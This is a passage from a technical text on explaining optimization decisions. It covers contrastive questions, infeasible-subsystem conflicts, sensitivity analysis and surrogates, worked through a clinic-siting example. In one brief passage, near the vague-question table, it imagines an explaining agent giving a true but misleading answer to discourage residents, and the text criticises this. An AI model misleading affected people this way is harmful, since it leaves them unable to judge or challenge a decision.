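| Why does this action not happen within a certain period? | 2 | Include it within the period | None |

The participants asked about actions in the plan more than four times as often as about actions missing from it, perhaps because a video shows only what happens. West's residents, however, are concerned about something missing from the plan. An authority that tests its explanations only on its own planners might hear "why North?" many times before anyone asks "why not West?"

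The usual input language for planners has no direct way to require a particular action, so Krarup and colleagues change the problem. They invent a new fact, "this action has happened", which only that action can make true, and add it to the goal. Any ordinary planner then has to include the action to reach the goal. Afterwards they check the new plan against the original problem.

In a mixed-integer program, a single equation is usually enough, even for questions about timing. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, work with project schedules in which $x_{j,t}$ equals 1 if activity $j$ finishes at time $t$. If a user asks why activity 24 does not finish before time 41, the extra constraint is

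$$\sum_{t=1}^{40} x_{24,t} = 1.$$

An answer often leads the user to ask another question. Krarup and colleagues describe this exchange as a negotiation in which the user adds, drops or combines constraints and sees a new plan each time. The negotiation may end with the user accepting the original plan, preferring one of the alternatives, or rejecting them all.

The negotiation can also reveal a preference that nobody wrote down. West and East would reach more than twice as many people who have no other clinic as the chosen plan would, but with 1,000 fewer visits. An authority that learns this might well prefer West and East.

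### When the question is vague

"Why not West?" has at least five readings, and they don't have the same answer.

| What the residents may mean | Best plan | Visits (thousands) | Cost of the foil (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic in West, whatever else has to change | West + East | 16 | 1 |
| West instead of North | West + East | 16 | 1 |
| West instead of East | West + South | 14 | 3 |
| West instead of East, with North still open | None: it would cost 11 | | |
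| West as well as North and East | None: it would cost 15 | | |

Each row is true of the optimization model. An agent that wanted to discourage the residents could use the last row to tell them that a clinic in West would put the plan 5 over budget. But that answer fails the test of prediction, because someone who believed it would expect West to stay closed until the budget reached 15, whereas the solver opens West as soon as the budget reaches 11.

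The first row is the best default because its constraint is the loosest. No tighter reading can have a lower cost, so this one gives West the best chance. If the agent uses a tighter reading, it should say what it kept fixed.

Questions about groups are ambiguous in another way. If someone asks why the authority chose North and East, the foil could be any plan that does not open both, or any plan that opens neither. The solver returns West and East under the first reading, for a loss of 1 thousand visits, and West and South under the second, for a loss of 3 thousand. Lera-Leri and colleagues use both readings for the same question about a group of activities, one when they list the question and the other when they discuss it. The two readings are easy to confuse, and using the second in place of the first would triple the reported loss in the clinic problem.

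A solver may also return a plan that satisfies the wording of a foil but not its purpose. Krarup and colleagues give an example from a warehouse, where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. The original plan takes 20 time units. A user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4, that is, prepare it to hold a pallet. When the solver has to include that action, Tom drives to shelf 4, sets it up, drives away, and carries on as before. The new plan takes 23 time units, and nothing uses the shelf.

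Krarup and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter version, in which the requested action has to contribute to a goal through an unbroken chain of causes. The new plan takes 29 time units. Tom now carries a pallet to shelf 4, puts it down, picks it straight back up, and delivers it somewhere else. This formally counts as a contribution because Tom could not have put the pallet down on a shelf that nobody had set up. But the user presumably wanted to know whether shelf 4 could help, and neither 3 nor 9 extra time units is a good answer to that. People should see the alternative plan as well as the extra time it takes, because a silly plan is the clearest sign that the formal version of the question is too literal.

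### Finding the constraints responsible

Solving again shows how much the foil would cost, but not what stands in its way. To find that out, ask for the impossible: a plan that satisfies the foil and is also at least as good as the chosen plan. For a clinic in West, the demands are

$$x_W = 1, \qquad 5x_N + 4x_E + 3x_S + 6x_W \le 10, \qquad 10x_N + 7x_E + 5x_S + 9x_W \ge 17.$$

No combination of open and closed clinics meets all three, but each pair can hold together:

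- Without "West open", North and East is a solution.
- Without "cost at most 10", North and West is a solution, with 19 thousand visits at a cost of 11.
- Without "visits at least 17", West and East is a solution.

A set of constraints like this is an *irreducible infeasible subsystem* (IIS), which means that the constraints cannot all hold together, but dropping any one of them lets the rest hold. Here, a plan with a clinic in West cannot both stay within the budget of 10 and bring 17 thousand visits.

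The explanation needs all three parts. Shortening it to "the budget rules out a clinic in West" would make it false, because clinics in West and East together cost exactly 10, which is within the budget.

The requirement on the value is easy to forget. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026) describe a similar method for answer set programming in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*. In answer set programming, users write a problem as logical rules and a solver looks for sets of facts that fit them. To explain why a fact is in a solution, they force it to be false, keep all the other facts unchanged, and ask why no solution remains. If a solution does remain, they conclude that the original fact was a free choice and that no better explanation exists.

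In the clinic problem, that would be the wrong conclusion. If we close East and leave the other sites alone, North by itself is a feasible plan. It is a bad plan because it provides only 10 thousand visits, but it is ruled out only by the requirement of 17 thousand.

Sometimes the demands are compatible, as they would be if West's forecast were 10 thousand visits. The answer to the residents would then be that their plan tied with the chosen one.

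Lera-Leri and colleagues use only the IIS and do not solve for the best alternative plan. They argue that numerical comparisons make poor explanations because people prefer causes. But the IIS for West would be the same if the best plan with a clinic there brought 12 thousand visits instead of 16 thousand. Residents deciding whether to challenge a forecast need to know whether they lost narrowly, so the reply should include both the IIS and the number of visits that would be lost by choosing the foil.

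### Extracting a conflict by deletion

With three constraints, anyone can find the conflict by inspection. For longer lists, the simplest method is the deletion filter:

1. Start with a list of constraints that cannot all hold.
2. Take out one constraint and ask the solver whether the rest have a solution.
3. If they do, the constraint is necessary, so put it back. If they don't, leave it out for good.
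4. Repeat with the next constraint until each has had one turn.

The remaining constraints form an IIS. They are still infeasible together, because the method drops a constraint only if the rest conflict without it. They are also irreducible, because the method kept each one only when removing it would have made the list at that point feasible. That list included every constraint in the final one, so removing the same constraint from the final list makes it feasible too.

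The clinic problem has a hidden assumption that this method can bring to light. Suppose we allow the solver to open any fraction of a clinic, and then add the requirement that North, East and South each open fully or not at all as three more constraints on the list. (West doesn't need one, since the foil already opens it fully.)

| Constraint taken out | Do the rest have a solution? | Result |
|---|---|---|
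| West open | Yes: North and East | Keep |
| Cost at most 10 | Yes: all four clinics | Keep |
| Visits at least 17 | Yes: West and East | Keep |
| North all or nothing | Yes: West and four fifths of North | Keep |
| East all or nothing | No | Drop |
| South all or nothing | No | Drop |

The fractional plan from the solver's search, West and four fifths of North, matches the chosen plan's 17 thousand visits. So the conflict depends on North being indivisible, but not on whether East and South are.

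Explanation software may leave such a condition out. Lera-Leri and colleagues, for example, define constraints over variables whose permitted values are already fixed, so "all or nothing" can never appear among the reasons. This omission can matter because a clinic can open part-time, even though nobody would build four fifths of one. A North clinic that opened four days a week instead of five might cost about 4 and receive about 8 thousand visits. Residents could propose this if they knew that the argument against West depended on the all-or-nothing assumption.

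The deletion filter is slow because it needs one solver run per constraint. For the supply network that Xie's system planned, the plain version would take almost a million runs. An alternative starts with an empty list and adds constraints until no solution is left, and some algorithms combine the two methods. Commercial solvers have specialized heuristics that are much faster.

### Several conflicts and several repairs

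Suppose the residents ask instead why the authority did not choose North and West, the pair with the most visits. The list now has four constraints: North open, West open, cost at most 10, and visits at least 17. It contains two different IISs:

- North open, West open, cost at most 10.
- West open, cost at most 10, visits at least 17.

The first gives the obvious answer, that the two clinics together cost 11. The second is the earlier conflict, which is a strange answer to this question because North and West would easily bring 17 thousand visits.

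The order in which the deletion filter tests constraints determines which conflict it returns. If it starts with "North open", it drops that constraint immediately and returns the second conflict. If it starts with "visits at least 17", it returns the first conflict. Constraints tested earlier are more likely to be dropped, so an agent should start with the ones it would rather leave out of the explanation.

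There is also more than one way to repair the list. A *minimal correction* is a set of constraints whose removal makes the rest compatible, with nothing removed unnecessarily. Here there are three:

- Drop "West open", and the original plan is a solution.
- Drop "cost at most 10", and North and West is a solution.
- Drop both "North open" and "visits at least 17", and West and East is a solution.

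The conflicts and the corrections determine each other. A correction has to remove at least one constraint from every conflict, since any conflict left intact would keep the list infeasible. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and the minimal corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. "West open" and "cost at most 10" are both in both conflicts, so removing either one is enough. "North open" is only in the first conflict and "visits at least 17" is only in the second, so they have to be removed together.

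The rule also works in reverse. Any set that hits all three corrections must include "West open", "cost at most 10", and one of the other two constraints, which gives back the two conflicts.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use this result, which goes back to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s, to connect two kinds of explanation for classifiers. One is a smallest set of input features that guarantees the prediction, and the other is a smallest set that could change it. They prove that each kind consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other, so an algorithm for one can help to list the other. The same is true of conflicts and corrections in an optimization model.

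Their terminology can confuse readers coming from optimization. They call the second kind "contrastive", although it is closer to what other researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs. (Deleting the whole budget is a drastic repair, and finding the smallest sufficient increase takes a different calculation.)

Their setup also divides the constraints into background knowledge, which has to hold, and the rest, which an explanation may question. Residents who ask about North and West are not offering to withdraw the question, so both "open" constraints can go into the background. The only conflict left is then "cost at most 10", which is also the only correction. Treating legal requirements, such as a minimum number of staff, as background could likewise keep explanations from presenting them as negotiable.

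#### Choosing which conflict to show

The number of IISs can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so an agent usually has to choose one. Size is the most common criterion, because short explanations are easier to understand. Lera-Leri and colleagues tested whether finding the smallest IIS is worth the extra computing time. They compared the IIS that the commercial solver CPLEX happens to find with the smallest one, computed by an algorithm called FORQES. FORQES took 40,000 times as long on average, but the two IISs were the same size in about 70% of cases, and the smallest was smaller by more than two constraints in only 7%.

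That is a convincing argument against always searching for the smallest conflict, but the first conflict the solver finds may not be the right one to show. Both conflicts for North and West have three constraints, and only one of them answers the question sensibly. Other researchers have developed methods that choose conflicts according to the user's preferences. For an affected person, I expect relevance to matter more than a difference of one or two constraints.

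#### Breaking a long conflict into steps

Even an irreducible conflict can be too long to take in at once. Step-wise explanation divides it into a chain of small deductions, each using only a few constraints and the facts established so far. For a clinic in West, the chain could be:

1. West is open and costs 6, which leaves 4 of the budget.
2. North costs 5 and has to open fully or not at all, so it stays closed.
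3. The remaining 4 buys at most 7 thousand more visits, by opening East.
4. That makes 16 thousand visits, which is less than 17 thousand.

The IIS contains the same information, but the chain shows how the constraints combine and where indivisibility enters the argument (step 2). The order of the steps comes from the explanation, not the solver's run, so an agent should not present them as what the solver did.

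### Turning a conflict into a graph

Lera-Leri and colleagues organize long conflicts as a graph instead. Their running example is a project with 30 activities that share four resources. Some activities have to wait for others, and the shortest possible schedule takes 43 time units. When the user asks why activity 24 does not finish before time 41, their system, X-MILP, does the following:

1. It adds the constraint that activity 24 finishes by time 40.
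2. It adds the constraint that the project takes no more than 43 time units.
3. It asks CPLEX for an IIS of the combined list.
4. It draws a node for each constraint in the IIS and connects two nodes if their constraints share a decision variable.
5. It labels each node using a template, such as "Activity *j* must be completed", or a sentence naming the activities that make a resource scarce at a certain time.

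The result is a "graph of reasons", which is always connected. Suppose an IIS split into two groups of constraints with no variables in common. Each group is smaller than the IIS, so each has a solution. Since the groups share no variables, the two solutions together would solve the whole IIS, which is impossible.

So every reason in the graph has some connection to every other, though it may be weak. An edge means only that two constraints share a variable, not that one leads to the other, so the reader still has to work out the argument. In the clinic problem, the graph adds nothing to the list because the budget and the visits involve all four sites and so connect to every other constraint. Project schedules suit the method better because a rule such as "activity 3 comes before activity 8" involves only a few variables.

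Only the translation of questions and the sentence templates depend on the type of problem, but an expert has to write those for each new type. (A language model could write the sentences instead, which brings risks of its own.)

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested X-MILP on 1,440 scheduling problems with 30, 60 or 90 activities, asking eight types of question about each. The median time to find an IIS was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem, and more than three quarters of the explanations took less than a minute. Questions about why an activity did not finish earlier took much longer to answer than most others, and the researchers do not yet know why.

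The other test used 240 auctions in which bidders offer a price for a bundle of goods, and the solver picks the bids that bring in the most money without selling anything twice. Explanations for small auctions took, on average, no more than a few hundredths of a second. For one type of medium-sized auction, explanations averaged 550 seconds, 20 times as long as finding the winning bids. Large auctions of every type but one were hard.

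An explanation can thus be harder to compute than the decision. Every IIS requires a proof that no plan both satisfies the foil and matches the optimum, and the deletion filter repeats such tests many times. An agent should test explanations on problems of realistic size before promising them on request.

### Explaining routes by looking nearby

Considering only small changes to the plan takes less computation. Lerouge, Gicquel and colleagues (2024) developed such an approach in *Modeling and generating user-centered contrastive explanations* with DecisionBrain, a French company whose software assigns technicians to jobs and plans their routes. Its clients often ask about details of a plan, and answering them by hand is slow.

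Lerouge and colleagues wrote sixteen question templates, all about inserting a task into an employee's day, exchanging one task for another, or changing the order of tasks. Each template defines a *neighborhood*, the set of plans that the change could produce. If a user asks why Ellen does not do task 27 just after task 17, the neighborhood contains only plans that insert task 27 at that point in her route. Her start times may shift, but all other employees keep their schedules.

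The system first checks for simple obstacles. For instance, Carlotta cannot do task 12 because it requires skill level 2 and she has level 1. If it finds none, the system calculates the earliest time the employee could start the new task, given the tasks before it, and the latest start that leaves time for the tasks after it. The new task fits only if the earliest start is no later than the latest. For example, the system tells the user that Ellen could finish task 27 at 4:37 p.m. at the earliest, but that the task is available only until 3 p.m.

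The answers come in three forms:

- A *proof-like* explanation names constraints that rule out the whole neighborhood, as with Ellen and Carlotta.
- An *argument-like* explanation gives one example, either the best feasible plan in the neighborhood or, if none is feasible, the plan that comes closest.
- A *positive* explanation admits that the user's suggestion works and improves the plan.

The third form exists because software for large routing problems usually relies on heuristics that do not guarantee the best plan. The alternative a user asks about can therefore be better than the system's plan, and a system that could only justify its own plans would have to output a false reason for rejecting it.

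Lerouge and colleagues also accept a conflict that is not irreducible. They prefer a set of constraints that they can describe in a few sentences, even if it includes one more than necessary. That seems a sensible trade-off for users with no training in optimization.

They tested the system on 96 plans based on anonymized company data, with 17 to 80 employees and 55 to 2,014 tasks. For thirteen of the templates, half the answers took less than about 0.12 seconds, and the slowest took less than 4 seconds. The other three templates allow the employee's whole day to be reordered, which creates far more possibilities. The system answered 70% to 91% of those questions within the 15-second limit, depending on the template.

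In exchange for speed, a negative answer covers only the neighborhood, so it does not show that Ellen could never do task 27 in a good plan. Perhaps she could if a colleague took over one of her morning jobs. The clinic example has the same limit. The last row of the table of readings correctly states that adding West to the chosen plan would make it worse by 15, but it does not show that a different plan with a clinic in West loses by only 1 thousand visits. Some of the templates make their scope explicit, with wording such as "even if it means changing the order of the activities". The answers should be equally explicit about whose schedules the system kept fixed.

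## Measuring how the answer responds to its inputs

A contrastive explanation compares two plans on the same data, but many questions are about what would happen if the data changed. The finance office may ask how much one more unit of budget would improve the result. West's residents may ask how wrong the forecasts would have to be before the plan changed. *Sensitivity analysis* is the study of how the best value and the best plan respond to such changes. The solver produces many of the answers as a by-product when decisions can be fractional, but the same numbers can be badly wrong when decisions are yes-or-no, as with the clinics.

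### Putting a price on the budget

A *linear program* is an optimization model with a linear objective, linear constraints, and variables that may take fractional values. The relaxation of the clinic problem is a linear program, and its best plan is to open North, East and a third of South, which gives 18⅔ thousand visits.

To prove that no plan does better, suppose the authority charges each clinic $y$ thousand visits for every unit of budget it uses. Write $v_i$ for the visits at site $i$, in thousands, and $c_i$ for its cost. Then, for any price $y \ge 0$, no plan can bring more than

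$$10y + \sum_i \max(0,\; v_i - c_i y).$$

The first term is the multiplier times 10, the most units the clinics can use between them. The second term is the sum, over all sites where the difference is positive, of the site's visits minus the multiplier times the units it uses. A multiplier of 2 gives a bound of 20 thousand visits, and a multiplier of 1.5 gives 19 thousand. The lowest bound is 18⅔ thousand, at a multiplier of 5/3 (about 1.67), and it exactly equals what the relaxed plan achieves.

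Finding the price with the lowest bound is the *dual* of the original problem. If a linear program has a best solution, the lowest bound always equals the best value, a result known as *strong duality*. Solvers find both at once, and so can report three kinds of number:

- The **shadow price** is the best value of $y$. Amaldi, in *Foundations of Operations Research*, defines it as the most a company would pay for one more unit of a resource. With one more unit of budget, the relaxed plan would bring 1.67 thousand more visits.
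- The **reduced cost** of an option is what its resources cost at the shadow prices, minus what it contributes, as LINDO's *Analyzing Solutions* puts it. For West, that is 6 × 5/3 − 9 = 1. West would need 1 thousand more visits before it was worth opening any part of it in the relaxed plan.
- The **range** is how far one input can move before the other numbers stop applying. The price of 1.67 holds for budgets from 9 to 12, because over that range every extra unit goes to South.

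In a true linear program, an explainer can report these numbers unchanged. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026), which presents a software library for this kind of analysis, gives the example of a furniture factory. A chair earns 40 and takes 2 units of labor and 1 of material. A table earns 30 and takes 1 unit of labor and 2 of material. With 100 units of labor and 80 of material, the best plan is 40 chairs and 20 tables, for a profit of 2,200. Material has a shadow price of 6.67, which holds for supplies between 50 and 200 units. When Fellahi removed 20 units of material and solved again, the profit fell by 133.33, which is 20 times the unrounded shadow price.

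The ranges apply to one change at a time. In the factory, the plan stays best if the profit on a chair rises by up to 20, or if the profit on a table falls by up to 10. But if the chair profit rises by 15 and the table profit falls by 8, the factory should make only chairs. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis of the Optimal Value of Linear Programming* (Xu and Burer, 2015) describes an older safeguard called the 100-percent rule. The rule expresses each change in the objective as a percentage of its allowed maximum, and the plan remains best as long as the percentages add up to no more than 100. Here the changes are 75% and 80% of their maximums, which add up to 155%, so the rule does not guarantee that the plan stays best.

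Xu and Burer go further and study the best and worst optimal values when limits and objective coefficients vary together within a given region. These values are hard to compute in general, so they develop bounds. The bounds apply only to the optimal value, not to the plan that achieves it.

### When there is more than one shadow price

Suppose the budget were exactly 9. The relaxed plan would open North and East in full and nothing else. An extra unit of budget would go to South and add 1.67 thousand visits, while a cut of one unit would reduce East's share and lose 1.75 thousand visits. Every price from 1.67 to 1.75 gives the same lowest bound, 17 thousand, so a solver could correctly report any of them.

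This is a case of *degeneracy*, where more constraints hold exactly at the solution than are needed to determine it. Five hold exactly here (the budget and one limit on each site), and four would be enough. Degeneracy is common in practice. Fellahi ran three solvers on AFIRO, a small standard test problem with 27 constraints. All three found the same best value, but for one constraint HiGHS and Gurobi returned a shadow price of −2.27 and CPLEX returned 0. An agent explaining the CPLEX output could tell a reader that this constraint didn't matter, while one using Gurobi would say that it did.

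The ranges become ambiguous too, because solvers usually calculate them for whichever basis they end on. With a budget of 9, one basis gives a shadow price of 1.67 for budgets from 9 to 12, and another gives 1.75 for budgets from 5 to 9. *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming: just be careful!* (1997) reviews the problems with standard software and describes two alternatives to relying on a basis, one of which uses the optimal values. The simplest remedy for an explainer is to give one rate for a small increase and another for a small decrease, and to check both by solving again.

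### Why the prices fail for yes-or-no decisions

The authority can't open a third of a clinic, so it needs to know how the best *real* plan responds to the budget:

| Budget | Relaxation (thousand visits) | Best real plan | Visits (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | North + East | 17 |
| 10 | 18.67 | North + East | 17 |
| 11 | 20.33 | North + West | 19 |
| 12 | 22 | North + East + South | 22 |
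| 13 | 23.5 | North + East + South | 22 |
| 14 | 25 | North + South + West | 24 |
| 15 | 26.5 | North + East + West | 26 |

At a budget of 10, the shadow price of 1.67 thousand visits per unit is wrong for both a cut and an increase. Cutting one unit loses no visits, because the chosen plan leaves a unit unspent, and adding one gains 2 thousand. In the relaxation, the gain per extra unit falls from 1.67 thousand visits to 1.5 thousand. For real plans, the gains from successive units are 0, 2, 3, 0, 2 and 2 thousand visits, so no single rate describes them.

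The reduced costs are no better. The best real plan that includes South brings 15 thousand visits, so South would need 2 thousand more to tie. Yet its reduced cost is zero, which suggests it is on the verge of getting a clinic, because the relaxed plan already opens part of one there. West's reduced cost of 1 matches its true shortfall only by coincidence.

The same calculation can also lead someone to reject a good option. Jensen and Bard, in *Sensitivity Analysis*, explain that you can test a new option in a linear program by calculating its reduced cost, without solving the program again. Suppose a proposed mobile clinic costs 1 unit of budget and would bring 1 thousand visits. At the shadow price it would have to bring 1.67 thousand, so the relaxation leaves it out. But the actual plan leaves exactly one unit of the budget unspent, and spending it on the clinic would raise the total to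 18 thousand visits.

Nor can an explainer take the ranges for the forecasts from the relaxation:

| Site | Forecast (thousands) | Relaxed plan stays best | North and East stays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 8.33 or more | 9 or more |
| East | 7 | 6.67 or more | 5 or more |
| South | 5 | 4.5 to 5.25 | 7 or less |
| West | 9 | 10 or less | 10 or less |

If North's forecast fell to 8.5 thousand, the relaxed plan would not change, but West and East would overtake North and East. The relaxation is too generous about North and too strict about East. (The 100-percent rule does carry over if we use the ranges in the last column, because the forecasts that make a given plan best form a convex set. North can lose 0.5 thousand visits while West gains 0.5 thousand, but no more than that.)

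Fellahi gives a more drastic example, in which a factory assigns five tasks to three production lines. In the relaxation, a unit of capacity has a marginal value of 0.5 on line A and zero on the other two lines. But in the real problem, adding one unit to line A saves 2, and removing one unit from line C leaves no feasible assignment.

Software does not always warn about this. When Fellahi requested shadow prices for an integer problem, Gurobi, CPLEX and SCIP raised errors, but HiGHS returned 0.0 without a warning. An agent given that zero could easily report that more budget would not help.

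The relaxation does give an upper bound on the visits any real plan can bring. At the price of 5/3, that bound is 18⅔ thousand, of which North contributes 1⅔ thousand. Without North, the bound falls to 17 thousand, so no plan that leaves North closed can bring more visits than the chosen one.

### Solving again for each value

The reliable way to find out how a yes-or-no decision responds to an input is to change the input and solve again. The budget table took seven runs. It misses no changes in the decision, because all the costs are whole numbers and the decision can't change between one whole-number budget and the next. An explainer can also delete a constraint, which Fellahi calls the integer counterpart of a shadow price. With no budget limit, the authority would open all four clinics and serve 31 thousand visits, so the limit reduces visits by 14 thousand.

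For most inputs, a grid of trial values leaves gaps. In *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix*, Derval, Ernst and colleagues (2024) stress that even a fine grid guarantees nothing between its points. Suppose building costs rise by the same percentage everywhere. The best plan brings 17,000 visits if costs rise by 10% and 15,000 if they rise by 20%. The drop comes just after 11.1%, when North and East no longer fit the budget, but a grid with steps of 10% does not show that. Because higher costs never help, we at least know that the best plan brings between 15,000 and 17,000 visits for any rise between 10% and 20%. If changing an input loosens some constraints and tightens others, the best value can jump up and down between neighboring grid points.

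Derval and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds that hold over the whole interval. Their tightest lower bounds were off by about 5% on facility location problems, which resemble the clinic problem. On power plant scheduling problems they were off by 47.5%, so those bounds are correct but explain very little.

Solving again also takes time. In Fellahi's tests on linear programs with 200 constraints, keeping the solver's state between runs made each scenario 9 to 19 times faster with the best setup for each solver. On a small integer problem, doing so cut HiGHS's time only from 86.9 to 86.2 milliseconds, because almost all of that time went to searching for whole-number solutions. An agent that has to answer hundreds of "what if" questions about a large plan needs a way to reuse that search.

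### Price functions

One way is to replace the single price with a *price function*, a formula that gives an upper bound on the best value for every budget. The short proof that North and East is optimal already contains one. That proof combined constraints and rounded down, and each step still works if we write $B$ for the budget instead of 10:

$$\text{visits} \le 7\left\lfloor \frac{B+1}{4} \right\rfloor + 3\left\lfloor \frac{B+1}{6} \right\rfloor$$

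The brackets mean "round down to a whole number". The formula gives 17 for budgets of both 9 and 10. North and East costs 9, so this proves, without running the solver again, that cutting the budget by one unit would not reduce the number of visits. For a budget of 11, however, the formula gives 27, far above the true value of 19 and even above the relaxation's 20.33.

*Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Deza, Badilla and Dey, 2026) credits Wolsey with developing the general theory of price functions and their use in sensitivity analysis. As in the example, a price function built to prove the answer for one budget may be useless for a budget one step away, and finding a function that is exact everywhere would amount to solving the problem for every budget.

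### Reusing the search tree

The search tree is a poor explanation of a plan, but it is good evidence for answering "what if" questions. The eleven subproblems of the clinic search end in six branches, and every possible plan belongs to exactly one of them. Each branch has its own relaxation, and so its own shadow price for the budget:

| Branch | Bound at budget 10 | Price per unit | Bound at budget 11 |
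|---|---|---|---|
| South and West closed | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| South closed, West open | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| South open, East and West closed | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| South and West open, East closed | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| South and East open, North closed | 16.5 | 1.5 | 18 |
| South, East and North open | Infeasible: costs 12 | | Still infeasible |

The largest number in the last column is 19, so no plan with a budget of 11 can bring more than 19 thousand visits. The plan North and West brings exactly that many. We can therefore prove from the stored tree, without a new search, that one more unit of budget adds 2 thousand visits.

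Schrage and Wolsey introduced this idea in 1985 for changes to constraint limits. Deza and colleagues extended it to changes in the objective and the constraint coefficients, such as the forecasts and the building costs. The formula at the start of this section gives a valid bound for any nonnegative price, so they keep the old price for each branch, put the new data into the formula, and take the weakest bound across the branches.

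If West's forecast rises to 10 thousand, for example, the bound for the second branch rises to 18 thousand. The true best value is still 17 thousand, so the bound is valid but not exact. Better prices would not tighten the bound, so the search would have to split that branch again, on North.

Old prices can also give a loose bound, especially in branches that used to be infeasible. Such a branch has no best price, so Deza and colleagues choose the smallest prices that make its bound at least 50% worse than the best value. For the last branch in the table, that price is 6.75. At a budget of 13 the branch becomes feasible, and this price gives a bound of 28.75 thousand visits. The price from the original relaxation gives 23.67 thousand for the whole problem, so the method uses that instead. It makes the same comparison at every split in the tree, working from the ends back to the start.

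Deza and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of problem: facility location, auctions for bundles of goods, power plant scheduling, and a network problem in which selected points can conflict. They solved 15 problems of each kind, stored the trees, and then asked 1,320 questions, each about a change to one input. Most changes were 1%, 5% or 10%. They avoided changes to the objective that would obviously leave the old plan best, such as making an open facility cheaper.

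The average gap between the bound and the true best value was at most 0.35% in every category when the objective changed, and at most 0.26% when constraint coefficients changed. Changes in electricity demand produced larger gaps, averaging up to 2.07%, with some individual gaps above 10%. When up to 10% of the inputs changed at once, by up to 10% each, the average gaps stayed below 3.7%.

The calculations also suit graphics processors, which can evaluate all the branches in parallel. The 360 questions about facility location took 93 milliseconds in total. Gurobi, running on an ordinary processor, needed 602 seconds to reach equally good bounds. Across the four kinds of problem, the method was roughly 2,000 to 240,000 times faster. These times exclude the original search and loading the tree, which is reasonable if people ask many questions about the same plan.

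The main limitation is that the original search must use plain branch and bound, without the simplifications and extra constraints that make commercial solvers fast. With a limit of 12 hours, plain branch and bound solved only 549 of 1,000 facility location problems and 68 of 250 power plant problems, and Deza and colleagues chose their test problems from the solved ones. The method may therefore be unusable for the largest plans, where it would save the most time.

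A bound also doesn't establish what the best plan would achieve. If the bound after a change is 18 thousand visits, no plan could bring more than that, but the best plan might bring fewer. To say that the best plan would bring 18 thousand, somebody has to find a plan that does.

A good plan for the changed problem lets us learn more from the tree. If the bound for all plans that open a certain clinic is worse than the value of this good plan, the clinic stays closed in every best plan. In the facility location tests, a single such pass settled about 62% of the yes-or-no decisions in 15 to 44 milliseconds. The 62% figure is optimistic because the tests used the true best value of each changed problem for the comparison, which a user would not normally know.

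### Fitting a simple formula to nearby answers

All these methods need access to the optimization model, and most handle one question at a time. A *local surrogate* is a simple formula that approximates a complicated calculation near the present inputs. An analyst builds one by varying all the inputs at random, solving each version, and fitting a formula that predicts the answers, with more weight on versions close to the original. Researchers have long explained machine-learning models this way, notably with LIME.

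The usual approach fits a separate formula for the best value and for each decision, and these formulas may contradict one another. In *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025) give the example of maximizing $x_1 + x_2$ subject to $4x_1 + 4.1x_2 \le 10$. They varied the coefficient 4.1, fitted a line to each variable from a few samples, and used the lines to predict the solution at 4.1. The predicted solution needed 11.7 units when only 10 were available, so an explanation built on those lines would describe an impossible plan.

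Otto and colleagues call a set of formulas *coherent* if the decisions it predicts satisfy the constraints and produce the value it predicts. Their method, CLEMO, fits all the formulas together and adds a penalty for breaking either condition. It does not require the conditions to hold exactly, because there may be no simple formulas that satisfy them.

One test compared CLEMO with separate fits on 40 problems that resemble the relaxed clinic problem, with 25 items that could each be chosen in part. CLEMO reduced the constraint violations by more than 99% and the mismatch in value by more than half, but its prediction error was 10% to 12% higher. On a delivery problem with 16 clients and 4 vehicles, it reduced violations by only about 3%.

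The delivery problem shows what a surrogate adds to one-at-a-time ranges. The routes came from a heuristic that ran for five seconds, so there were no shadow prices to report. CLEMO could still rank the inputs, and its ranking showed that the cost of the routes depended mostly on the distances between the depot and its farthest clients. This is useful for a manager to know, and a range for any single distance would not reveal it.

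A smooth formula can still mislead when the true response comes in steps. A straight line fitted to the seven budgets in the clinic table has a slope of 1.57 thousand visits per unit. The slope describes the trend across budgets from 9 to 15 fairly well, but as an estimate of what one more unit would bring, it is about as wrong as the shadow price. An agent that reports a surrogate should give the region it covers and the size of its typical error.

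### Who can use these numbers?

One objection to sensitivity analysis is that it serves people who build optimization models and explains little to anyone else. The nurse in Aydın and colleagues' example learns nothing from a shadow price about why she has the night shift. Even specialists have trouble understanding solvers. Fellahi cites interviews by Lawless and colleagues with fifteen optimization developers, who saw the solver as a "magical box", powerful and trusted but opaque. One cause is that the numbers from sensitivity analysis often refer to variables the software created while translating the problem, rather than the ones the developer wrote.

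A more basic complaint is that the reports address the wrong question. Higle and Wallace (2003), in *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty in linear programming*, warn that, contrary to conventional wisdom, this routine analysis has shortcomings. *Decision making under uncertainty* (2000) discusses the common claim that a solution is fairly safe to use if it stays optimal over a wide range of inputs.

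The clinic example shows why that reasoning can fail. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, North would get 12 thousand visits and East 3 thousand, and the best plan is North and South. In the other, North would get 8 thousand and East 11 thousand, and the best plan is West and East. North and East is not the best plan in either future, so a sensitivity report would make it look like a mistake. But it has the highest average, 17 thousand visits, and the authority has to build before it knows which future it will get. Sensitivity analysis shows which plan would be best if the inputs were different and known, not which plan to choose when they are uncertain.

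The objection is convincing against a table of prices and ranges, but much less so against the results of solving again. "A budget cut of one unit would not change the plan" is a sentence that any finance officer can use. West's residents can use "You would draw level if your forecast were 1 thousand visits higher", because it points them to the figure worth checking. (Whether such sentences help people in practice is a separate question. Otto and colleagues, for instance, measured accuracy, coherence and stability, not understanding.)

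For the people affected by a plan, a change in the decisions often matters more than a change in the total. One more unit of budget would add 2 thousand visits, but East would lose its clinic.

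## Finding the smallest change that would alter the decision

Sensitivity analysis starts with a change to the data and works out its effect on the plan. West's residents start with the outcome they want, a clinic, and ask what would have to be different for them to get it. The answer is a *counterfactual explanation*, a smallest change to the problem's data that would make a plan of the desired kind optimal.

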